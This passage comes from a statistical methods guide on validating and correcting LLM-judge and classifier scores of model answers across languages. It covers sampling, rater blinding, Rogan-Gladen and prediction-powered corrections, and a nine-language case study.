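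In the sample, the scorer recognised 80 of 85 refusals, or 94%. But the 80 it recognised were in the first group, where each sampled answer represents two answers, and the 5 it missed were in the second, where each represents 18. Scaled up, the counts are 160 recognised and 90 missed, so the scorer's sensitivity is only 64%.

Even this figure is uncertain, because five missed refusals in 100 answers are compatible with a true share between about 1.6% and 11.3%, which puts the scorer's sensitivity between 44% and 84%. If the raters read 400 of the 1,800 answers and found 20 refusals, the sensitivity range would narrow to about 54–74%. Reading more of the answers labeled "refuse" would help much less, because the uncertainty is mainly about how many refusals the scorer missed.

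The team should choose the sample before it sees any results. Yeom and colleagues drew 1,080 responses before their judge had finished and without using its scores. They took one response for each combination of model, question set, question language and requested response language. The sample gives a fair overall picture of each model and each language, but it contains only 18 responses per model in each response language.

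Answers to the same claim often pose the same difficulty for the scorer. If a Swahili idiom in the prompt reappears in ten answers, the scorer may misread all ten. Labeling one answer to each of 100 claims therefore usually reveals more about the scorer's errors than labeling ten answers to each of ten claims. The bootstrap should resample whole claims with all their answers, or the interval will be too narrow.

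### How many answers to label

A small sample without errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If a scorer mislabels a share e of all answers, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, the 95% one-sided bound:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Answers checked, all labeled correctly | Highest plausible error rate |
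|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A team that finds no errors in 50 Swahili answers can rule out only error rates above 5.8%. If just nine of the 50 answers agree with the claim, only those nine test the scorer's sensitivity, and the scorer could still miss up to 28% of the answers that agree.

Most scorers make errors, and a team needs enough human-rated answers to measure them precisely. If a scorer recognises 85 of 100 answers that express agreement, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is roughly 78–92%. Comparing languages takes more answers, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 0.90 in English and 0.80 in Swahili, a team needs about 200 answers that express agreement in each language. If only a tenth of all answers do, a simple random sample would have to contain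 about 2,000 answers per language.

For a rare stance, the false positive rate matters more. If it is about 5% in both languages, and raters label 450 answers that lack the stance in each language, the margin of error for the difference between the two false positive rates is about 3 points. A measured language gap of 2 points could then be due to scorer error alone, but false positives alone could not explain a gap of 10 points.

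The team can later use the same human labels to correct the measured rates, so reading a few hundred answers per language is worthwhile even if the scorer is less accurate than hoped.

### Hiding the scorer's label and using several raters

In the first institute exercise, raters could see the judge's labels and which model had written each answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that raters in the agent exercise could also refer to the judges' evaluations. Raters who see a label may adopt it when they are unsure. Vij and colleagues report that Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered their own labels after reading the judge's output. The discrepancy rates in both exercises are therefore probably too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

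Yeom and colleagues hid the judge's output and the models' names from the reviewers, and locked the reviewers' ratings before comparing them with the judge's. Reviewers could mark a response as impossible to judge, which they did for 37 of the 972 responses in the analysis. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have counted as the judge's error.

However, only one person reviewed the responses requested in each language. If the Hindi reviewer was more generous than the English one, the judge would appear stricter in Hindi. The Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu tests in the first institute exercise also had one annotator each.

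A single rater's mistakes can make a good scorer look inaccurate, especially if the stance is rare. For example, a perfect scorer might label 1,000 answers, 100 of which are refusals. A rater who mislabels 5% of the refusals and 5% of the other answers would correctly label 95 refusals but also label 45 other answers as refusals. The scorer would label only 95 of the rater's 140 refusals as refusals, so its sensitivity would appear to be 68%.

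With a majority vote of three such raters, the scorer's sensitivity would appear to be about 94% if the raters make their mistakes independently. Raters should therefore label the answers separately and discuss disagreements only afterwards. A vote does not remove mistakes the raters share, such as a common misunderstanding of the instructions.

The team should keep the answers on which raters disagree. These answers are often hard for a scorer too, so dropping them would make the scorer look more accurate than it is. In the study by Hada and colleagues, GPT-4 scored such answers too high. Korean reviewers in the institute exercise often disagreed about answers that were safe but did not mention the legal or ethical problem. The team can report the scorer's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed answers, along with the share of disputed answers in each language.

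### When raters differ between languages

Raters in different languages may also apply different standards to the same content. In the first institute exercise, a model gave similar English and French answers to a question about how an agent might disable copyright enforcement. The French annotator judged them detailed enough to act on, but the English one did not.

The clearest example is *ValuesML*, a collection of news articles and party manifestos that Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) created for detecting human values in text. Its 66 annotators worked in nine teams, one for each language, and all followed the same guidelines to mark passages that appealed to values such as security or achievement.

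*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that 30% of the French and English sentences carry at least one value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of this gap may be real, because the texts differ. But Yeste and Rosso attribute it partly to the annotation teams' different habits, and warn that comparisons between the languages mix differences in the texts with differences in annotation. Annotators also agreed only moderately within each language, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.34 and 0.68.

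Raters' backgrounds may matter less than their training. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, with six people judging whether each tweet was related to sexism. The raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8% of the variation in the labels, and the content of the tweets mattered most. The study did not compare separately trained teams, so it does not show how much training matters. But it suggests that recruiting demographically similar raters in each language would not be enough to make their labels comparable.

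Survey researchers have a similar problem when they compare countries. If people in one country are quicker to call their health "good", the country may look healthier than it is. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who are alike in what it measures, such as health, tend to give the same answers wherever they live. Stance labels have it if raters in every language would give equivalent answers the same label. If the Hebrew team is quicker to mark a value, its labels can still show which of two Hebrew texts contains more values, but not whether Hebrew texts contain more than French ones.

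Some surveys ask respondents in every country to rate the same descriptions of invented people, which reveals differences in how each country's respondents use the scale. A stance study can do the same with anchor items, which are answers translated into every language and labelled by every team. If the English team labels 40 of 100 anchor items "agree" and the Swahili team labels 50, the 10-point difference comes from the raters or the translation, because both teams labelled the same answers. A 10-point gap between English and Swahili in the main study would then be weak evidence that the model's stance differs between the two languages.

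Bilingual raters can help separate the two causes. Some label the first half of the anchor items in English and the second half in Swahili, and others do the reverse, so nobody reads the same answer twice. If bilingual raters give both versions the same labels, the translation is probably sound, and the 10-point difference comes from the two teams' standards. Bilingual people may read polite or indirect answers differently from people who speak only Swahili, so the Swahili team is still needed.

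Anchor items are also useful for training raters. The ValuesML teams show that shared written guidelines are not enough. Teams can label a first set of anchor items, discuss their differences and agree on rules for hard cases, such as whether a warning makes harmful instructions acceptable. A second set shows whether the training worked. Teams should also record where the raters live and which dialect they speak, because both can affect the labels. In the institute exercise, the Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotator applied Canadian law.

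If the teams still differ after training, some comparisons may still be valid. Yeste and Rosso also compared languages by each value's share of all the values marked, which cancels out differences in how readily teams mark values, and reached the same conclusions. The equivalent in a stance study is the share of "agree" labels among answers that take a side. Suppose the English team labels 30 answers "agree", 20 "disagree" and 50 "neutral", while the Swahili team, which is quicker to see a stance, labels 48 "agree", 32 "disagree" and 20 "neutral". The agreement rates are 30% and 48%, but among answers that take a side, 60% agree in both languages. This works only if the Swahili team's extra labels are split between "agree" and "disagree" in the same proportion as the others, which can be tested on the anchor items.

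## Correcting the rate measured in one language

Researchers can use the same human labels to find a scorer's errors and to correct the rate it measures. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, then uses them to estimate the true rate from the measured one. Prediction-powered inference estimates the scorer's average error and subtracts it from the measured rate. Both methods correct the rate in one language at a time.

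### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. Their correction solves the measured-rate formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the reversal case above, the scorer measured 31.25% agreement in language B, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected rate is (0.3125 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.2125 / 0.85 = 25%, which is the true rate. The numerator subtracts the 10% that the scorer would measure if no answer agreed. Dividing by 0.85 is necessary because each extra percentage point of true agreement raises the measured rate by only 0.85 points.

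Edwards, Zivich and colleagues suggest in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a team without validation data can still try a range of plausible error rates. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity from 0.85 to 0.95, the corrected rate in this example lies between 20% and 29%.

### The margin of error

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the corrected rate is less certain than the measured one. Lee and colleagues use this formula for its variance, which Edwards and colleagues trace back to the 1978 paper:

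variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A = measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n

B = (1 − corrected rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀

C = corrected rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

Here n is the number of scored answers, m₀ is the number of human-labeled answers without the stance, and m₁ is the number with it. A is the uncertainty from scoring a limited number of answers. B is the uncertainty from estimating specificity, which matters more when most answers lack the stance. C is the uncertainty from estimating sensitivity, which matters more when most answers have it. The division enlarges all three terms, and more so for a worse scorer.

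With 1,000 scored answers and 100 human-labeled answers of each kind, the 95% margin in the example grows from 2.9 points before correction to 6.3 after. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the margin would be 3.4. About two thirds of the variance comes from estimating B, so more human labels on answers that do not agree would reduce the margin most. Scoring 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce it only to 5.4.

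Simple margins like these can be unreliable in small samples. Lee and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary correct and incorrect labels before calculating the interval, and shift its centre slightly. In the example, their method gives an interval of 17.6% to 30.8%, while the simple formula gives 18.7% to 31.3%.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, so a study with many answers to each claim again needs a bootstrap that resamples whole claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an equivalent bootstrap for many pairs of review comments on each of 82 scientific papers. Each of the 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, and reapplied the correction.

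### How to divide the human labels

Because B and C are rarely equal, labeling the same number of answers with and without the stance is usually not the best use of raters' time. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. The team then divides its remaining labels so that overall:

m₀ / m₁ = (1 / measured rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

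In the example, this ratio is 2.2 × √2 = 3.1, so of 200 human labels, 151 should go to answers that do not agree and 49 to answers that do. This split reduces the margin from 6.3 to 5.7 points.

Raters can't tell which answers agree without reading them, so at a true rate of 25% they would have to read about 400 random answers to find 100 that agree. A random sample of 200 would contain about 50 that agree and 150 that do not, which is almost exactly the recommended division. The formula makes more difference when the stance is rare. With a true refusal rate of 2% and a scorer whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the formula gives 14 refusals among 200 labels, whereas a random sample would contain about four.

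### Does the correction work?

In the simulations described earlier, uncorrected intervals usually missed the true rate. When Lee and colleagues corrected them with 200 human labels, the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates tested. Dividing the labels adaptively made the intervals shorter.

They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to correct its estimates of six models' win rates. The correction reduced the average bias for all six. The intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide.

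A correction can also add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected win rates put the six models in the right order in 86 of 100 trials, but the corrected ones did so in only 46. With Gemini 3 Flash, the correction raised the number of correct orders from 0 to 37. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for the correction, it helped with GPT-4.1 too, raising the number from 61 to 75.

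### When human labels alone are more precise

A team could ignore the scorer and report the rate among the answers that raters read. In the example, human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers give a margin of 6.0 points, and the corrected rate's margin is barely smaller, at 5.7. With 400 human labels and the same 1,000 scored answers, the human labels alone give a smaller margin than the corrected rate, 4.2 points compared with 4.7. The Rogan-Gladen correction is worth using only if the scorer is accurate and has labeled many more answers than the raters have.

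Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate the scorer must be for the correction to beat human labels alone when the number of scored answers is unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, the correction does better only for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 only for those between 6% and 94%. A refusal rate of 2% is outside both ranges.

None of the seven judges placed on this scale using Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another test, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends partly on the task. Users' preferences are harder to predict than most stances, so a good stance scorer may do better.

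### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that needs neither sensitivity nor specificity:

corrected rate = measured rate − average error in the validation sample

As before, a false positive counts as an error of +1 and a missed answer as −1.

Suppose the scorer again measures 31.25% agreement in 1,000 answers, and raters label another 200 answers chosen at random. They label 50 of these "agree", and the scorer misses 3 of those 50. It also wrongly labels 15 of the other 150 "agree". The average error is (15 − 3) / 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 25.25%.

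The 95% margin combines the uncertainty of the measured rate with that of the average error:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the scorer's labels / n + variance of the errors / m)

Here m is the size of the validation sample. The variances are 0.215 and 0.086, which gives a margin of 5.0 points. If the scorer makes few errors, their variance is small, and a modest validation sample is enough. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' applications, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labeled images with the method and 449 without it.

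A later version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the scorer counts:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (measured rate in the other answers − measured rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the scorer's labels. The best weight is the covariance between the scorer's and the raters' labels, divided by the variance of the scorer's labels and by 1 + m/n. In the example it is about 0.61, so the corrected rate is 25% + 0.61 × (31.25% − 31%) = 25.2%.

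The next table compares the methods on these data.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 31.25% | 2.9 |
| 200 human labels alone | 25.0% | 6.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 25.3% | 5.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25.25% | 5.0 |
| PPI++ | 25.2% | 4.2 |

The scorer alone has the smallest margin only because that margin leaves out the scorer's systematic error. The margin for PPI++ is slightly too small, since the weight is also an estimate.

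The order of the corrections in the table is expected from theory. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, if the validation sample is random. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the original method. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

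With a suitable weight, PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), but the gain can be negligible. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain where a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison and judges that did little better than chance. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide for PPI++ and 76–96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. By a rough calculation, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 24–26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

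*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's and the raters' scores. The judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example it is 0.62. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

### When the validation sample differs from the study

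Prediction-powered inference needs a validation sample that is representative of the answers in the study. The Rogan-Gladen correction only needs the scorer to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the validation sample as on the study's answers, so the true rate can differ between the two.

Suppose a team validates the scorer from the example on a set in which half the answers agree, while only a quarter do in the study. The average error in the validation set is 0.10 × 50% − 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 points, compared with 6.25 in the study. Prediction-powered inference would therefore estimate the rate at 28.75% instead of the true 25%, and a larger validation set with the same share of agreement would not fix this. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 25%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations and therefore prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction.

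Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same idea when the mix of labels changes. They estimated the number of plankton in images from 2014 using human labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. From the 2013 labels, they estimated how often the classifier confused plankton with other matter, then used those error rates to correct the count from its 2014 labels.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between the validation sample and the study, for example if the team validated the scorer on another model's answers. In the Japanese results of the institutes' joint exercise, the judge measured a refusal rate of 17% for model 1, but the true rate was 38%. Correcting the measured rate with model 2's sensitivity gives only 25%. Subtracting the average error on model 2's answers happens to give a closer estimate, 35%, but this is due to chance.

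The correction also depends on how the team drew its sample. In the earlier example of 2,000 Swahili answers, raters found 20 false positives among 100 answers labeled "refuse" and five missed refusals among 100 others. Scaled up to all 2,000 answers, these counts give a true rate of 12.5%. Without this scaling, the average error appears to be +7.5 points, and prediction-powered inference turns the measured 10% into 2.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives −9.6%, because choosing answers by the scorer's label distorts the apparent sensitivity and specificity. If the team weights each group by its share of the 2,000 answers, both methods give 12.5%.

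The team must also avoid using the validation answers to develop the scorer. If it rewrites the judge's instructions until they work well on the 200 validation answers, the errors on those answers will understate the errors elsewhere. The team should settle its sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume a plan fixed in advance, though newer versions allow a team to choose answers based on earlier labels.

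The safest design for a stance study uses a random sample of each model's answers in each language. Both corrections are then valid, and PPI++ is more precise. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when a team must reuse an older validation set in which the stance was more or less common than in the current answers.

### Correcting three labels

With three labels, the measured rates are the confusion matrix multiplied by the true rates, so multiplying them by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true ones:

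true rates = inverse of the confusion matrix × measured rates

The three-label scorer described earlier measured 38% agree, 32% neutral and 30% disagree. The first row of its inverse matrix is 1.128, −0.149 and 0.064, so the corrected rate of agreement is 1.128 × 38% − 0.149 × 32% + 0.064 × 30% = 40%. The other two rows give 20% neutral and 40% disagree. All three corrected rates match the true rates.

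Each column of the matrix needs enough human labels. That scorer called 30% of disagreeing answers neutral, and with 80 disagreeing answers in the validation sample, this figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the sample had shown 40% instead, that one inaccurate entry would have changed the corrected rates to 41% agree, 11% neutral and 48% disagree, reducing the neutral rate by almost half.

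Lee and colleagues tested the method on their simulated judge that favoured the middle of a six-grade scale, using 200 human labels. The true number of "weak accept" items was 250. The judge's average count was 312, and the correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, and the correction changed the judge's average count from 322 to 280, replacing an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. The published standard errors imply that the corrected counts for these two grades typically varied by about 37 items between simulations, and the uncorrected counts by about 10. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels, or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades.

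A team that needs only an average score can skip the matrix and use prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the average error from the measured average. In the three-label example, a representative validation sample would show an average error of about 0.08, the amount by which the measured average was too high.

### Scorers near chance and impossible rates

If a scorer labels answers "agree" equally often whether or not they agree, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The Rogan-Gladen correction then divides by zero, and the measured rate contains no information about the true rate. A scorer only slightly better than this is almost as useless: if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, and the numbers of scored and human-labeled answers are the same as in the first example, the margin of error is about 83 points either way.

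In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges assessed whether Gemma 3 12B had answered biology questions correctly. Sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for one judge and 1.18 for the other, where chance would give 1. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. PPI++ gave more accurate estimates because the weight it puts on a judge's labels approaches zero as the judge approaches chance, so the estimates relied mostly on the human labels.

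The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. It is negative whenever the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate, which happens easily with rare stances. In the earlier example of a true refusal rate of 2% measured as 6.8%, the corrected rate would be −0.2% if the validation sample happened to give a specificity of 0.93 instead of 0.95. A measured rate above the estimated sensitivity gives a corrected rate above 100%.

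Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the corrected rate depends heavily on one person's result in the validation study. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In the validation study, the test had wrongly flagged one of 32 people without HIV, which gives a specificity of 0.969 and a corrected rate of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval includes zero. With no false positives among the 32, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been negative.

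*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used even less data. For one of its film catalogues, it estimated the judge's specificity from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Some studies replace negative rates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did. A slightly negative rate may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates came from answers unlike those in the study. Reporting only zero can hide this problem, so teams should also report the original estimate.

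Corrections based on sensitivity and specificity can't help if the scorer never detects the stance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen correction would estimate the defect rate in that batch as zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. With a random validation sample, prediction-powered inference would give the rate the reviewers found, because every defect in the sample would count as an error of −1.

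## Correcting the difference between languages

Correcting the rate in each language also corrects the gap between languages, provided the team estimates the scorer's errors separately for each language. If those errors differ between languages, a correction based on pooled human labels can make a false gap wider, even though pooling gives more precise estimates of the error rates from the same number of labels.

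### Pooled and separate error rates

In the reversal case above, the true rates of agreement were 30% in language A and 25% in language B, but the scorer measured 26% and 31.25%. If the team pools equal numbers of human labels from the two languages, it gets a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.925. The table shows the gap between the languages after each correction.

| Correction | Language A | Language B | Gap in points (A − B) |
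|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31.25% | −5.25 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 23.9% | 30.6% | −6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, pooled average error | 24.9% | 30.1% | −5.25 |
| Either method, separate errors for each language | 30% | 25% | +5 |

The pooled Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts the same false positive rate from both measured rates and divides both by the same number, here 0.775. This divides the gap between the rates by 0.775, so the gap grows but keeps its sign. Pooled prediction-powered inference subtracts the same average error from both rates, so the gap doesn't change.

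Using separate error rates for each language removes the bias but leaves a wide margin of error. With 1,000 scored answers and 100 human labels of each kind in each language, the 95% margin on the corrected gap is about 9.3 points, so the interval runs from −4 to 14. Scoring 10,000 answers per language would reduce the margin only to 7.9 points. Even then, the team would need more than 600 human labels of each kind in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap.

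PPI++ uses the labels more efficiently. With 200 randomly chosen human-labeled answers per language and 1,000 others scored automatically, its margin of error on the gap between languages is about 6.3 points, compared with 8.7 for the human labels alone. That is still too wide to detect a 5-point gap. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports the same problem when comparing prompts. Its correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected estimate to replace direct human ratings of paired answers.

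A team might compromise by testing whether the error rates differ and pooling those that do not differ significantly. This is risky with small samples. With 100 labels of each kind, the difference in sensitivity between A and B would almost certainly be significant, but the difference in specificity, 0.95 against 0.90, usually would not. If the team kept separate sensitivities and pooled only the specificity, the corrected rates would be 27.4% in A and 27.1% in B. The real gap would almost vanish because the test was too weak to detect the difference in specificity.

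### A test with nine languages

Yeste and Rosso compared these corrections on real news articles and party manifestos from the ValuesML collection. Their test set has 14,569 sentences, which experts had labeled for 19 human values. The original documents were in nine languages, and the classifier read English translations. For each value, they compared the share of sentences expressing it in every pair of languages, which gives 684 differences. In the experts' labels, 126 of these are statistically significant, and a good method should find them.

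The classifier combines three models and gives each sentence a probability for each value. A threshold then turns each probability into a label. The researchers used a separate set of 523 labeled documents, about 58 per language, to choose thresholds and estimate errors.

#### Thresholds for counting

The number of values the classifier found depended largely on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it found 39% fewer values than the experts did. At the threshold with the best macro-F1, the accuracy measure introduced earlier, it found 28% more than the experts.

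Tuning for macro-F1 leads to overcounting because the measure does not count sentences correctly left unlabeled. A low threshold therefore gives a higher score for a rare value. The best threshold was between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on the training run, and only about a fifth of the sentences with probabilities in that range carried the value.

Yeste and Rosso recommend a threshold that makes the classifier use a label as often as the experts did. For example, if raters find a stance in 6% of the validation answers, the team sets the threshold so that 6% of those answers score above it. False positives and missed answers are then equally common and cancel out in the total. With these thresholds, the classifier's total was within 1% of the experts', and its macro-F1 was almost unchanged. When the thresholds were chosen from only 50 documents, the total was typically within 4.4% of the experts'.

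However, the errors did not cancel out within each language. With the same thresholds, the total for a single language was wrong by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

The method also needs a scorer that returns a probability or a score, because a judge that returns only "agree" or "disagree" has no threshold to adjust.

#### Counts shrink the differences and pooled corrections inflate them

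Yeste and Rosso plotted the estimated differences between languages against the experts' and fitted a straight line through zero to see whether the differences kept their size. A slope of 1 means that they did on average, and a slope of 0.58 means that a 10-point difference typically appears as 5.8 points. The next table gives the slope, the average error of the 684 estimated differences, and the share of the clear differences that each method found. A method found a difference if its own estimate was significant and had the right sign.

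| Method | Slope | Average error in points | Clear differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, threshold 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 42% |
| Counts, best macro-F1 threshold | 0.69 | 1.32 | 52% |
| Counts, matched thresholds | 0.58 | 1.29 | 49% |
| Averages of calibrated probabilities | 0.37 | 1.41 | 58% |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 1.60 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 1.27 | 3.43 | 10% |
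| Expert labels alone | – | 1.34 | 74% |
| Prediction-powered inference per language | – | 0.94 | 86% |
| Recalibration per language | – | 0.90 | 86% |

The last three methods have no slope because they use different documents from the reference labels. Random differences between the two sets of documents would make the slopes look too low.

Every kind of count shrank the differences between languages, as the attenuation formula predicts for a classifier that misses many cases. Averaging probabilities also shrinks them. The researchers first calibrated the probabilities, so that about 30% of the sentences given a probability of 0.3 expressed the value. This made the overall total exact but shrank the language differences even more. A calibrated probability reflects only what the classifier detects in a sentence. If Turkish texts more often express a value in ways the classifier does not detect,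 their average will be too low.

The pooled Rogan-Gladen correction had the opposite effect. It would have restored the right size if the classifier's error rates had been the same in every group, but they differed. The paper explains this with its other comparison, between manifestos and news. The classifier wrongly found the value "equality and justice for all" in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but in only 2.8% of such news sentences. It also found the value in 55% of the manifesto sentences that contained it, compared with 41% in news.

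Manifestos do express this value more often, so these errors exaggerated a true difference and roughly offset the shrinkage. The pooled correction then enlarged an estimate that was already about right, giving a difference of 30.4 points when the true one was 10.2. Across all 19 values, the extra false positives tended to occur in whichever group expressed the value more often.

In the invented example above, the pooled correction enlarged a gap that had the wrong sign. Here, no count from a trained classifier produced a significant difference with the wrong sign. The pooled correction enlarged gaps that mostly had the right sign. Both problems arise because the correction ignores differences in error rates between the groups.

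Separate error rates for each language removed much of this bias but were too noisy to be useful. The validation documents contained between 951 and 2,326 sentences per language, and the average value appears in only about 3% of sentences. In the language with the fewest sentences, the sensitivity for a typical value would therefore be estimated from about 29 sentences. If the true sensitivity were 0.40, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, and the correction would enlarge that error by dividing by a small number.

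Prediction-powered inference worked much better with the same documents. For each language, this method averages the calibrated probabilities and corrects the result for the classifier's average error on that language's labeled documents. Recalibrating the classifier separately in each language did equally well, and both methods identified 86% of the clear differences, compared with 49% for counts with matched thresholds. Using only the expert labels from the validation documents, without a classifier, identified 74%, so much of the improvement came from having labels in every language.

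Arawjo also found that correcting comparisons with prediction-powered inference kept the false alarm rate near the intended level on four sets of real judge scores.

#### How many documents are enough

With about 22 labeled documents per language, prediction-powered inference found 60% of the clear differences, while counts found 51%. With about six per language, the method did worse than counts. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend it for studies with about 20 or more labeled documents in each group.

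This does not mean that 20 labeled answers per language are enough for a stance study. A document in this collection has about 28 separately labeled sentences, so 22 documents contain more than 600. Sentences from the same document resemble each other, so they give less information than 600 independent sentences would, but still far more than 22 answers with one stance label each.

#### The slope correction

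A team with fewer labels can estimate how much its scorer shrinks differences between languages and correct every difference by the same factor. If differences in the validation sample shrink to 0.6 of their true size (a slope of 0.6), the team divides each measured difference by 0.6, so a measured gap of 3 points becomes 5. This takes fewer labels because the team estimates one slope from all the languages together instead of a separate error for each. Even with 25 labeled documents in total, the estimated slope stayed near 0.6.

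The correction raised the slope on the test documents from 0.58 to 0.90. It reduced the average error of the clear differences from 2.25 to 1.83 points, but raised the average error of all 684 differences from 1.29 to 1.54, because it also enlarged small differences that were mostly noise. With the correction, 50% of the clear differences were detected, about the same as before, because dividing a difference by 0.6 also divides its margin of error by 0.6, so a difference that was not significant usually stays that way.

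A single slope may also be wrong for a particular language. When Yeste and Rosso left out each language in turn and used the slope from the other eight, the corrected differences were about the right size on average. But the slope after correction ranged from 0.53 for French, where differences remained far too small, to 1.57 for Hebrew, where they became far too large. Using a slope from another kind of comparison was worse. The slope for languages made differences between manifestos and news about 48% too large.

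Like the pooled Rogan-Gladen correction, the slope correction can't change the sign of a gap. It suits studies of the average size of differences between languages, but it doesn't help a team determine whether a particular gap is real.

#### What carries over to stance scoring

The study used machine translations of human-written texts, so its classifier did not have to process nine languages. A scorer that processes the original texts may make errors that vary more between languages. Most of the results also come from a trained classifier rather than an LLM judge.

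The researchers tested a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, and its counts were worse. With examples in the prompt, it found 61% or 86% more values than the experts, depending on the setup. It also reversed one difference between manifestos and news. The experts found the value of excitement and novelty in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, but the model found it in 1.7% and 4.9%. Current models are far stronger, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a modern judge would make such an error.

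A more important limitation is that a different team labeled each language, and some teams marked values more readily than others. A correction based on a team's labels reproduces that team's habits. If the Hebrew team marks values too readily, prediction-powered inference will raise the Hebrew rates to match, and the result will count as a success because the same team labeled the test documents. The 86% therefore measures agreement with nine teams, and some of the differences between languages may be differences between teams. A stance study can use the anchor items described earlier to estimate how much of a corrected gap comes from its raters.

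### When a correction survives a change in the data

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works if the true rate changes between the validation data and the study. Yeste and Rosso found it much less accurate than prediction-powered inference. The two results are compatible because the correction works only if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the ValuesML texts they differed between groups, so error rates pooled over all groups were wrong for each group.

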